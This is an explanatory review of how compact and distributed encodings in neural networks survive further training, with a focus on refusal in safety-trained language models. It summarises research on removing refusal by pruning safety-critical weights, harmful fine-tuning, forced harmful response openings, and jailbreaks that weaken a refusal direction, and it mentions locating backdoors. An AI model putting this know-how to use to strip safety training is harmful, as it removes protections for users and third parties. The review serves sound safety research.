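# Compact and Distributed Encodings of Learned Concepts, and How Well They Survive Further Training

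## What compact and distributed encodings are, and what can damage them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. As training adjusts the weights, the network learns to encode patterns in its data, such as whether an image contains a curve, a noun is plural, or a request asks for help with a crime. An encoding is compact if it depends on few of the network's components and distributed if it depends on many. Whether further training destroys compact encodings more easily than distributed ones is an open question with practical consequences.

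How well an encoding survives further training matters in practice because language models are trained in stages. A company first trains the model on a very large body of text, then on examples of good conduct, and often again on new tasks. Customers may then train it further on their own data. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that companies offering this service want customers to adapt a model without breaking its safety training. The trait most at stake is refusal, the trained behaviour of declining harmful requests. If compactness makes a trait fragile, developers have a reason to spread refusal through the network.

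Fragility is useful when developers want to remove something a model has learned. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the input sets off. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced one backdoor to 0.42% of a model's components, and switching those off cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4%.

### Weights, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models studied in this literature. Each layer multiplies lists of numbers by matrices of weights and applies a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with every input, while the weights do not. A neuron usually means one position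 in a list of activations, just after the nonlinear function. Each layer also contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

A training program repeatedly measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, works out which small change in the weights would reduce the error fastest, and makes that change. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a network that has already been trained, usually with a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

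A feature is a concept or pattern that a network represents internally. Most research assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic illustration from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Some directions in the space behave like "gender" and others like "royalty". The hypothesis has held up well enough to build on, but it does not hold everywhere. The days of the week, for example, seem to need more than one dimension.

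In the notation of Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a layer's activation on an input x is a weighted sum of feature vectors:

a(x) = f₁(x)·φ₁ + f₂(x)·φ₂ + …

The number f₁(x) measures how much of the first feature the input contains, and the vector φ₁ is the direction that represents it. The length of φ₁ is the feature's strength. Two features overlap if their vectors are not at right angles. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and "curved" has the vector (1, 0) while "yellow" has (0.6, 0.8). An input that is yellow but not curved produces the activation (0.6, 0.8), so a later layer that reads curvature from the first neuron alone gets 0.6 instead of 0. Subtracting three quarters of the second neuron's activation from the first corrects this error, so overlap alone does not prevent an accurate readout. But when there are more features than dimensions,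 no linear readout can separate all of them exactly.

### Rank, with a two-by-two matrix

Several of the measurements in this field count directions inside a weight matrix. Take the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as long, and it leaves (1, −1) exactly as it was. Those two directions describe everything that M does. Singular value decomposition is the general procedure for finding such a description. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a stretching factor, the singular value. Here the singular values are 3 and 1, and the pieces are

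- a matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), for the direction (1, 1);
- a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), for the direction (1, −1).

The two pieces add up to M. The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero, so M has rank 2 and each piece alone has rank 1. Rank is a crude measure because it counts a direction with a factor of 0.001 as much as one with a factor of 3. Effective rank corrects for this. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) computes it by turning the singular values into shares that sum to one (0.75 and 0.25 for M), taking the entropy −Σ p·ln p of those shares, and raising e to that power. The effective rank of M is about 1.75, and it would be exactly 2 if both singular values were equal.

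### Compact in one sense, spread in another

The first piece of M has rank 1, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have, but all four of its weights are nonzero. Similarly, a rank-1 matrix with a thousand rows and columns can have a million nonzero weights. A matrix of the same size with ones down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only a thousand nonzero weights, but its rank is 1,000. A claim that some behaviour is compact therefore needs to state the unit of measurement, such as rank or number of nonzero weights, because results in one unit do not carry over to another.

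Whether a feature is compact also depends on whether we count neurons or directions. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and a feature's vector has the value 1/64 in every position. The feature is maximally compact when counted in directions, because it occupies a single direction of length one, but it involves every neuron in the layer. Switching off any one neuron removes 1/4,096 of the signal read out along that direction, while removing the direction removes all of it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this a trivial sense of "distributed", because rotating the axes would put the whole feature on one neuron without changing the geometry. The difference still matters when neurons are deleted. If one neuron is deleted at random, a feature stored on a single neuron has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being lost entirely and is otherwise unaffected, while the spread-out feature always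 loses 1/4,096 of its signal. The average loss is the same, but the spread-out feature has a much smaller worst-case loss.

Published figures for refusal are given in several different units. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the parts of Meta's Llama-2 chat models that matter for safety and little else. It found about 3% of the weights by one method and about 2.5% of the ranks by another. In a model with seven billion weights, 3% is still about 200 million weights. Yu and colleagues used larger units and found 3.03% of attention heads together with 0.79% of neurons. They use "neuron" for any output of a weight matrix followed by a nonlinear function, whereas Wei and colleagues use it for a single entry in a weight matrix.

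An encoding can be compact by layer, a still coarser unit, even when it involves many neurons. *Tripwire* (2026) describes a selection of 2,500 safety-related neurons in each of three models. Nearly all of them are in the middle and upper layers, with a peak around layers 12 to 16 in two Llama models and layers 15 to 21 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

The last sense concerns where in the response a behaviour is decided, rather than where in the network a feature sits. Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training, token by token, and found that the training had mostly changed the first few tokens of the response. A Llama-2 base model with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests. When they forced its response to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. When they forced the safety-trained version to begin with the first five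 tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful output 42.1% of the time. Refusal of this kind is compact in the sense that it depends heavily on the first few tokens, and developers can make it less so without knowing anything about neurons. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training schedule that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 as standard preference training did. That result doesn't show how many weights or directions now carry the behaviour.

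### Superposition

Networks appear to represent far more features than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and they showed how it works in a network small enough to draw. They trained the network to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list.

A network can store two features in a single dimension by representing the first as positive and the second as negative. It stores one number, h = x₁ − x₂, and recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works when only one feature is present. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, for example, then h is 0.8 and both values are recovered correctly. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, however, h is 0.3, so the first feature is recovered as 0.3 and the second as 0. If both equal 1, h is 0 and both features are lost. The scheme is therefore useful only when the two features rarely occur together. If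 each is active 5% of the time, independently, both are active on one input in 400.

Five features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon if they are equally important and rarely active. Each feature then has two fifths of a dimension. When one feature is active, its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, appear about 0.31 active, and the other two appear negatively active. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and subtracting a small constant before the ReLU removes the 0.31. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

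*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy model with all features equally important. The feature vectors can stay at right angles as long as the network represents no more features than it has dimensions. Beyond that they have to overlap, and for a while the network still drops some features before it represents all of them.

Superposition is one kind of distributed representation, but the term also covers others. Olah separates the meanings with examples from a 1989 neuroscience paper by Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A local code gives each of the sixteen coloured shapes its own neuron. A compositional code needs eight neurons, one per colour and one per shape, and represents a red square by switching on the neurons for red and square. A dense code, which is superposition taken to its limit, needs only four neurons, because four neurons that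 are each on or off have sixteen possible combinations.

If one neuron is removed from each code, the local code loses one object, and the compositional code loses, for example, the colour red in every shape. In the dense code, the sixteen objects collapse into eight pairs whose members can't be told apart, so every object is affected. The dense code spreads each object over the largest share of its neurons and is damaged the most by losing one.

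### Three kinds of damage

Removing a neuron is one of several ways to damage a feature, and probably the least common outside a laboratory. Researchers remove components deliberately, through ablation, which switches a component off to see what depended on it, and pruning, which removes it permanently. When Wei and colleagues deleted a small set of safety-critical weights, the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing) rose from zero to over 90%, while general ability stayed mostly intact. They had chosen those weights by scoring every weight by its effect on the model's refusals, then discarding the ones that also mattered for ordinary tasks, so the deletion is a worst case. A network that loses the same number of weights at random may be barely affected.

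Further training on unrelated data can damage an encoding by changing many weights slightly, in directions not chosen for their effect on refusal. Severe loss of earlier learning in this way is called catastrophic forgetting. Training aimed at the feature itself instead pushes against the behaviour at every step. An attacker may do this to remove refusal, or a developer to remove dangerous knowledge.

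Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on harmless and harmful data. Their Llama-2 chat model, with seven billion weights, started at an attack success rate of 1.5%. Fine-tuning it on three harmless datasets raised the rate to 3.3% for school mathematics, 15.4% for writing database queries and 23.4% for summarising conversations. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers raised the rate to 88.9%, and it had already passed 87% after six training steps. For Google's Gemma model of similar size, the harmless datasets raised the rate from 1.8% to at most 2.9%, but the harmful one raised it to 81.6%. Evidently, a model that resists accidental damage can still have almost no resistance to deliberate damage.

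Results about deleting weights are a poor guide to the effects of further training. Wei and colleagues also froze the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning, but this helped only against minor modifications. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the old mechanism. If so, training could defeat a behaviour without changing the weights it currently depends on.

A model can lose a behaviour without losing the underlying feature. Masip and colleagues distinguish what training can do to a feature vector from what it can do to the layers that read it. Training can rotate the vector towards other features, so that they overlap more, or shorten it until the feature fades. It can also leave the feature fully recoverable but misaligned with a later layer, which still reads from the old direction. This misalignment is in principle easy to repair by adjusting the later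 layer. Later layers cannot restore a faded or overlapping feature, however, because the information no longer reaches them cleanly. A test that only counts refusals will record the same failure in all of these cases.

### Distributed is not the same as redundant

A distributed encoding may have no redundancy, as the four-neuron code shows. A redundant encoding has several pathways, each sufficient without the others, so it can lose some and still work. People who expect spreading a feature to protect it are usually assuming this redundancy.

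Suppose a behaviour runs through ten pathways, and a round of further training breaks each with probability 0.2. The probability is invented to illustrate how the result changes with the arrangement of the pathways.

| What the behaviour needs | How the pathways fail | Calculation | Chance of losing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single pathway, with no others | – | 0.2 | 20% |
| All ten | independently | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ | about 89% |
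| Any six of the ten | independently | chance that five or fewer survive | about 3% |
| Any one of the ten | independently | 0.2¹⁰ | about 1 in 10 million |
| Any one of the ten | all together or not at all | 0.2 | 20% |

Spreading the behaviour over ten pathways that must all work raises the risk of failure from 20% for a single pathway to 89%. If any one of the ten is enough, failure is almost impossible. Real features probably fall between these cases, as in the "any six" row, where the behaviour survives some losses but fails after too many.

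Refusal in current models seems easy to damage, even though recent work has found that it involves several features. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed a single direction from the activations of four models, and the attack success rate rose sharply, which should not happen if the other features could take over. They also tested six kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusal), and all six weakened that same direction, by as much as 83%. They conclude that any redundancy among the features is not functional, so finding many features involved in refusal does not prove that refusal has a backup. These results don't settle how the features would hold up under further training, because neither removing a direction from the activations nor using a jailbreak prompt changes the weights.

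The bottom row of the table matters as much as the others because the figure of one in ten million holds only if the pathways fail independently. If each pathway still fails 20% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a common cause that disables all ten together, the chance of losing the behaviour is about 2%. That is roughly two hundred thousand times the independent figure, and adding a hundred more pathways exposed to the same cause would not lower it. In a neural network, further training could be a common cause, because it adjusts all the weights in response to the same error. When training rewards compliance with harmful requests, it acts on every pathway that leads to refusal. The pathways may also all depend on one earlier feature that marks a request as harmful, in which case damage to that feature would disable them together, however well separated they are in later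 layers.

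## What the mathematics of small weight changes predicts

How much further training weakens a behaviour depends on how far the weights move and how sensitive the behaviour is to movement in that direction. For small updates, a standard formula combining the two implies that random updates weaken a compact encoding no more than a distributed one on average. But an update in a sensitive direction, whether by chance or design, can weaken the compact encoding far more.

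### The damage from one update

Take a model with n weights and an update Δ, the list of changes that training makes to them. One measure of the damage to a behaviour is the average drop in the log-probability that the model gives to its old responses. For refusal, those are its refusals of harmful requests. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old responses and the new, is zero if nothing changes and can never be negative. It therefore has a minimum at Δ = 0. Its slope there is zero, and the leading term in its expansion is quadratic:

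damage ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

F is the n-by-n Fisher information matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the derivatives of a response's log-probability with respect to weight i and weight j.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Then F is p(1 − p). If the model refuses half the time, F is 0.25, and the estimated divergence from changing w by 0.2 is ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005. The exact divergence is the same to three decimal places.

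With more weights, sensitivity depends on direction. F has n eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it. The matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), from the explanation of rank, could be the Fisher matrix of a model with two weights. Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the predicted effect of an update of length one is 1.5 in the direction of (1, 1) and 0.5 in the direction of (1, −1).

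These directions are in weight space, not activation space. In this section, an encoding is compact if its sensitivity lies along only a few eigenvectors of F, however many weights those eigenvectors involve.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with measured losses of alignment in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B over 30 tasks. The predictions accounted for 99.1% of the variation.

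### What a random update costs

Now let the update have length η and a completely random direction. No direction is special, so on average each eigenvector receives an equal share, 1/n, of the squared length η². Multiplying each share by half the eigenvalue and adding up gives

expected damage = η² × trace(F) / 2n

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives the equivalent result for independent random noise on every weight. Rank does not appear in the formula, so one large eigenvalue and many small ones with the same sum give the same average.

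This example compares two features at n = 1,000 and η = 1. The compact feature has one eigenvalue of 100, and the spread-out feature has a hundred eigenvalues of 1. All their other eigenvalues are zero.

| | One eigenvalue of 100 | A hundred eigenvalues of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | about 0.07 | about 0.007 |
| Damage from the unluckiest 1% of updates | above 0.33 | above 0.07 |
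| Damage from the worst-aimed update | 50 | 0.5 |
| Length of aimed update needed for damage of 50 | 1 | 10 |

Most random updates damage the compact feature less than the spread-out one. Its median loss is about 0.02, against 0.05 for the spread-out feature, but rare large losses make up the difference. The two features differ most under aimed updates. An update that puts 1% of its squared length on the compact feature's one sensitive direction causes a loss of 0.5, which equals the spread-out feature's worst-case loss. However, an attacker who can keep training only has to move the weights ten times as far to do the same damage to the spread-out feature.

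The comparison holds the trace fixed, but spreading out a real feature might not. If the spread-out feature had a hundred eigenvalues of 100, its average loss would be 5, a hundred times the compact feature's, and its worst-case loss would still be 50. A training method that spreads out refusal could make it more fragile on average if the method added sensitive directions without making each one less sensitive.

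### Real updates are not random

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random weight changes with deliberately damaging ones in three models with seven or eight billion weights. They scored the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. In random directions, the scores stayed almost unchanged up to some distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions did not lower the safety score when the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.01. When they searched for the most damaging direction instead, every score had already collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

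Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues found that the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to a version its developer had fine-tuned on similar data behaved much like a random one. A direction from one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, caused damage sooner. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction from ten steps of training on harmful examples, while the other abilities held up.

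Training computes each update from errors in the model's output, so it mainly changes weights that affect the output. Some of those weights also affect refusal. For example, training on almost any helpful answer makes the model more likely to begin by answering, and whether it refuses depends heavily on the opening tokens.

Earlier training can also give the drift a direction. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning pulls a model partly back towards its state before alignment. The experiments compared changes in activations with a "reversion direction" derived from the model's training history. The cosine between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) was 0.429 after a single update and 0.647 by step 20. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Blocking movement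 along the reversion direction cut harmful output from 19.0% to 8.5%, so the drift seems to cause some of the damage. However, activation changes are only indirect evidence about directions in weight space.

### How a safe start can turn unsafe

A developer might try to protect refusal by removing the part of each update that lies along the sensitive directions. A proof published in February 2026 gives conditions under which doing this only at the start fails. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) restated the proof's framework, which centres on the Alignment Instability Condition, in June.

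Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, so that training first moves the weights in the direction −g. The sensitive subspace contains the d eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, and P is the projection that keeps only the part of a vector inside it. The condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: each of the d largest eigenvalues is at least λ, and all the others together add up to no more than a small number ε.
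- Initial orthogonality: the gradient is almost at right angles to the sensitive subspace, with ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The vector (∇g)g is the acceleration of the weights, and the condition requires enough of it to point into the sensitive subspace.

The proof treats training as a smooth path θ(t) that always follows the steepest descent of the fine-tuning loss. Near the starting weights θ*, the path is

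θ(t) − θ* = −t·g + ½t²·(∇g)g + …

The first term gives the initial direction of training, and the second describes how the path curves. Even if the initial direction avoids the sensitive subspace, the path may curve into it.

An example with two weights shows this. Let x be a weight required for the new task and y a weight that refusal depends on, both starting at zero, with a fine-tuning loss of −x − xy. At the start, changing y alone doesn't affect the loss, so training moves only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss, so training begins to move y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If the curvature of refusal along y is 100, the damage to refusal is ½ × 100 × (t²/2)² = 12.5t⁴. Doubling the training time from t = 0.1 to t = 0.2 therefore increases the damage sixteenfold, from 0.00125 to 0.02.

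The general theorem has the same form. Drift into the sensitive subspace grows with the square of training time, and damage grows with the square of the drift, so damage grows with the fourth power of time. If an update overlaps with the subspace from the start, drift grows linearly with time and damage grows quadratically.

For small t, a fourth power grows more slowly than a square, so the fourth-power law fits a model that holds steady for a while and then deteriorates quickly. The February paper uses the law to explain rapid safety collapse, but where refusal drops within the first few steps, direct overlap is the simpler explanation.

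### Experiments on two small models

The same paper tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, small models from Alibaba and Meta. To estimate F, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe responses, one weight matrix at a time, and compressed them by random projection. F's estimated eigenvalues fell steeply for every type of weight matrix. Some of that was inevitable because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the evidence for low rank is the steep decline within those 100. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also found a steeper decline for safety than for an ordinary task.

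The researchers then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets. They used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and LoRA, which restricts each weight update to a low-rank matrix. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
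| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful questions with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

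The paper concludes that fine-tuning always increased harmfulness, but Llama with LoRA scored 1.10 on two of the harmless datasets, slightly below the original 1.11.

For each fine-tuned model, the researchers also computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, which is twice the damage formula applied to the compressed update. Under full fine-tuning, the bad-advice datasets scored about as high as the openly harmful one, and the harmless datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples were an exception, with an overlap score not clearly different from those of the harmless data. With LoRA, overlap was not clearly related to harmfulness. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original F a poor guide.

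These results support the quadratic formula more than the bending argument. The researchers did not measure the acceleration (∇g)g, because computing it for a language model takes too much computation, and they did not check whether damage grew with the fourth power of time. The overlap score can be used to identify a risky model before anyone tests it, but only after training, because calculating it requires the finished update. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a high score may mean that the update is large, not that it points in a harmful direction.

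### How far the proof reaches

These predictions rest on a local quadratic approximation, which can fail badly when a behaviour is close to certain. If the one-weight model refuses 99% of the time, F is only 0.0099. For a change in w that brings refusal down to 50%, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.10, but the true value is 0.64 because the curvature rises along the way. The flat regions with sudden edges that Chen and colleagues found by counting right and wrong answers don't look quadratic either, though the landscape was smooth when they measured likelihoods. A model's probabilities can shift for some time before its answers change, so Batra and colleagues' close fit doesn't mean that a count of refusals would follow the same curve.

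The proof also assumes that the aligned model starts with exactly the ideal behaviour. Real models don't, so a small update can make refusal better or worse in proportion to the update's length. The February paper offers a weaker assumption in an appendix, but this amounts to assuming the quadratic lower bound directly. The formula still describes how far behaviour moves from its starting point, ideal or not, though some of the movement counted as damage may be improvement.

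The lower bound on drift is roughly ½γt² − εt, minus an error that grows as t³. It is negative, and therefore uninformative, until t exceeds about 2ε/γ, and it becomes uninformative again once the error is large. The final step, from drift to damage, has a more serious gap. The proof subtracts an error of order t³ from a damage term of order t⁴, but when t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴. At t = 0.1, it is ten times as large. The step works if damage is exactly quadratic, as in the example with x and y. For a real network, it needs a further argument that the cubic error is small enough. The February paper calls the degradation inevitable under its conditions. Turbal and colleagues also present these conditions as sufficient for degradation, but conclude more cautiously that protection fixed at the start "can fail".

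The proof relies little on low rank. The drift comes from curvature coupling, and the number of sensitive directions, d, does not appear in the final rate. Low rank makes initial orthogonality plausible, since a gradient can easily be orthogonal to ten directions out of a billion but not to half a billion. A distributed feature with the same coupling γ would have the same lower bound. If the acceleration pointed in a random direction, the average of γ² would be the acceleration's squared length times trace(F)/n, so the trace would again set the average. Compactness makes the drift worse only if the acceleration points toward the few sensitive directions more than chance would predict.

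In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a related result with no low-rank condition. They consider a model fine-tuned on a few examples with a squared-error loss, where the weights barely move. Training on each example moves the weights along directions that change the model's output on it. If every combination of these directions across the examples also changes the outputs on some other set of inputs, fitting the examples must change behaviour there too. In experiments with linear models and a small attention network, this spillover grew as the directions for the two sets of inputs overlapped more. Penalising movement away from the original weights made the update smaller but didn't prevent the spillover.

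The bound is uninformative for very compact features because it depends on the fine-tuning direction that affects the other inputs least. A hundred examples with one output each normally span a hundred directions. If the other behaviour is sensitive to only ten directions, some combination of the hundred leaves it unchanged, so the guaranteed spillover is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees damage only to behaviours whose sensitivity is spread over many directions. Fine-tuning may still damage a compact feature, but the theorem gives no reason to think compactness is the cause.

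*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also finds that overlap matters before rank, since the rank of a LoRA update affects forgetting only if the old and new tasks use similar subspaces. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) disputes that safety has a separate subspace in the weights at all. That is compatible with a low-rank F, because ordinary abilities may also depend on the few directions to which refusal is most sensitive. If they do, those directions would be hard to protect without interfering with new learning.

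### Redundant pathways

F describes the response to small changes to the current weights, so it can miss a backup pathway that matters only when another fails. *PLATE*, a paper on a fine-tuning method that tries to prevent forgetting, describes large models as highly redundant, with many pathways doing essentially the same job.

Suppose a model computes a refusal score s and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In one version, s = 10a − 2, with a single pathway of strength a. In another, s = 5a + 5b − 2, with two pathways of strengths a and b. All strengths start at 1, so both versions have a score of 8 and refuse more than 99.9% of the time. In both, F has one nonzero eigenvalue, because the score depends on only one weighted sum of the strengths. Deleting the single pathway cuts refusal to 12%, while deleting one of the two leaves it at 95%. Under the quadratic approximation, the first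 deletion should do four times as much damage as the second, but the true ratio, measured by KL divergence, is more than forty.

The backup pathway almost fully protects refusal against a single deletion, but it protects much less against training aimed at reducing refusal. Refusal depends equally on a and b, so a gradient that lowers the score weakens both at the same rate. To bring refusal down to 50%, training must reduce a by 0.8 in the first version, and both a and b by 0.8 in the second. This makes the total distance about 1.13 instead of 0.8, an increase of only 41%.

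## Experiments in small networks: overlap, strength and forgetting

The belief that distributed encodings are robust comes largely from connectionism, a 1980s research programme that modelled the mind with small neural networks. Its experiments suggested that these encodings could withstand the destruction of individual units. But when researchers then trained the same kind of network on something new, the distributed encodings collapsed.

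### Losing a unit and learning something new

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, trained a network to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words. It had 30 input units for letters, 20 middle units and 30 output units for elements of meaning. Each middle unit helped encode many words. After long training, the network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable and did not eliminate any single word. With one middle unit missing, the network failed 140 of 10,000 tests. A network with a separate middle unit for each word would have failed every test of the word whose unit was missing, or about 500 in 10,000.

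Spreading lowered the average loss here as well as the worst-case loss, because the output units were also connected to one another. These connections pulled a slightly wrong pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Sometimes that was the wrong meaning, and in 83 of the 140 failures the network produced exactly the meaning of another word.

Hinton and his co-authors also expected distributed encodings to survive new learning. They argued that if storing a new item changes very many weights very slightly, the changes add up for the new item and mostly cancel out for unrelated old ones. The argument doesn't cover related items, because their patterns are similar. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also raises its estimate that gorillas like them. Patterns at right angles to one another would not interfere at all, but a network that used them would lose its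 ability to generalise.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding one until it got all of them right, then trained it on 17 sums that involve adding two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list forget the first list much more gradually.

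French's review traces both the gentle degradation and the sudden forgetting to the same cause, a single set of weights shared by everything the network has learned. When one unit is deleted, the remaining units can compensate for it, but new training changes them all at once. McCloskey and Cohen's result is therefore evidence against the simple view that spreading an encoding protects it. It doesn't show that a compact encoding would have done better, because they did not compare the two kinds of encoding.

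### Overlap as the cause

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, attributed forgetting to overlap between the activation patterns of different items. He measured the overlap between two patterns by taking the smaller activation at each hidden unit and averaging these values over the units. For the patterns (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4), the smaller values are 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, so the overlap is 0.4.

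Overlap matters because of how training changes weights. The change to a weight leading out of a unit is proportional to that unit's activation. If a new item leaves a unit almost inactive, the outgoing weights stay almost as they were, and old items that depend on the unit are safe. French therefore tried to make the patterns more compact, with only a few active units each, by a procedure he called activation sharpening:

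1. Feed an input forward to the middle layer and record the activations.
2. Raise the activation A of the k most active units to A + α(1 − A), and lower that of the others to A − αA.
3. Treat the difference between the sharpened and original activations as an error, and adjust the weights leading into the middle layer to reduce it.
4. Run the input through the whole network and train on the output error as usual.

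With k = 1 and α = 0.2, the targets for the two patterns above are (0.68, 0.40, 0.32, 0.24) and (0.40, 0.68, 0.24, 0.32). Their overlap is 0.32, and repeating the procedure lowers it further until each pattern has one highly active unit.

French used a network with eight input, eight middle and eight output units. It learned eleven associations and then a twelfth, after which he tested one of the original eleven. The first attempt almost always went badly, so he counted how many training cycles the network needed to relearn the association. These are averages over 20 runs:

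| Units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

He stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the averages for the slow settings may be too low.

Counting the possible patterns helps to explain why two active units worked best. Eight units give only eight patterns with one active unit, too few for eleven associations, but 28 with two. Four active units give plenty of patterns, but two patterns chosen at random share two active units on average. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that provides enough distinct patterns. He also expected the network to generalise less well, since fewer units take part in each decision. In his measurements, compact patterns let the network relearn an old association faster, which is different from keeping it intact.

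A larger dataset complicated the diagnosis. In *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*, French (1994) trained a network with ten middle units to identify the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their votes. He then added ten invented members who voted like one party on six key issues but belonged to the other. The network forgot the original fifty completely. It took longer than an ordinary network to relearn them when only a few units were sharpened, and the same time when four were.

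The patterns for Democrats and Republicans now had low average overlap, but mainly because most units were inactive in both. The remaining overlap was in a few active units. When training changed the weights of one of these, very few other active units could compensate. This is the argument for redundancy and against very compact patterns.

French's alternative, context biasing, compares each item with the one before it. It pushes every middle unit's activation away from its previous value, more strongly when the two items' required outputs differ more. The resulting patterns used all ten units and still differed clearly between the parties. Relearning time fell by more than half compared with ordinary training. French concluded that the earlier improvement had come from separation between patterns, which low overlap by his first measure did not guarantee. The most durable encodings in this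 experiment were distributed but kept conflicting items apart.

All of these networks started untrained, so the experiments probably overstate how much models with extensive earlier training forget. French's review cites a 1993 study by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic interference disappeared when the network had first trained on random samples from a highly regular domain. New items then resembled those it had already learned, so learning them required little change to the network.

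### Following a single feature

French measured whole activation patterns, each of which may combine many features. Masip and colleagues built a model in which the movement of each feature can be calculated. It reads a layer's activation, the weighted sum of feature vectors, with a vector w called a probe:

ŷ = w·(f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …)

The output ŷ is the model's prediction. How cleanly a feature can be read depends on its allocated capacity, which compares the feature's own strength with its overlap:

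Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

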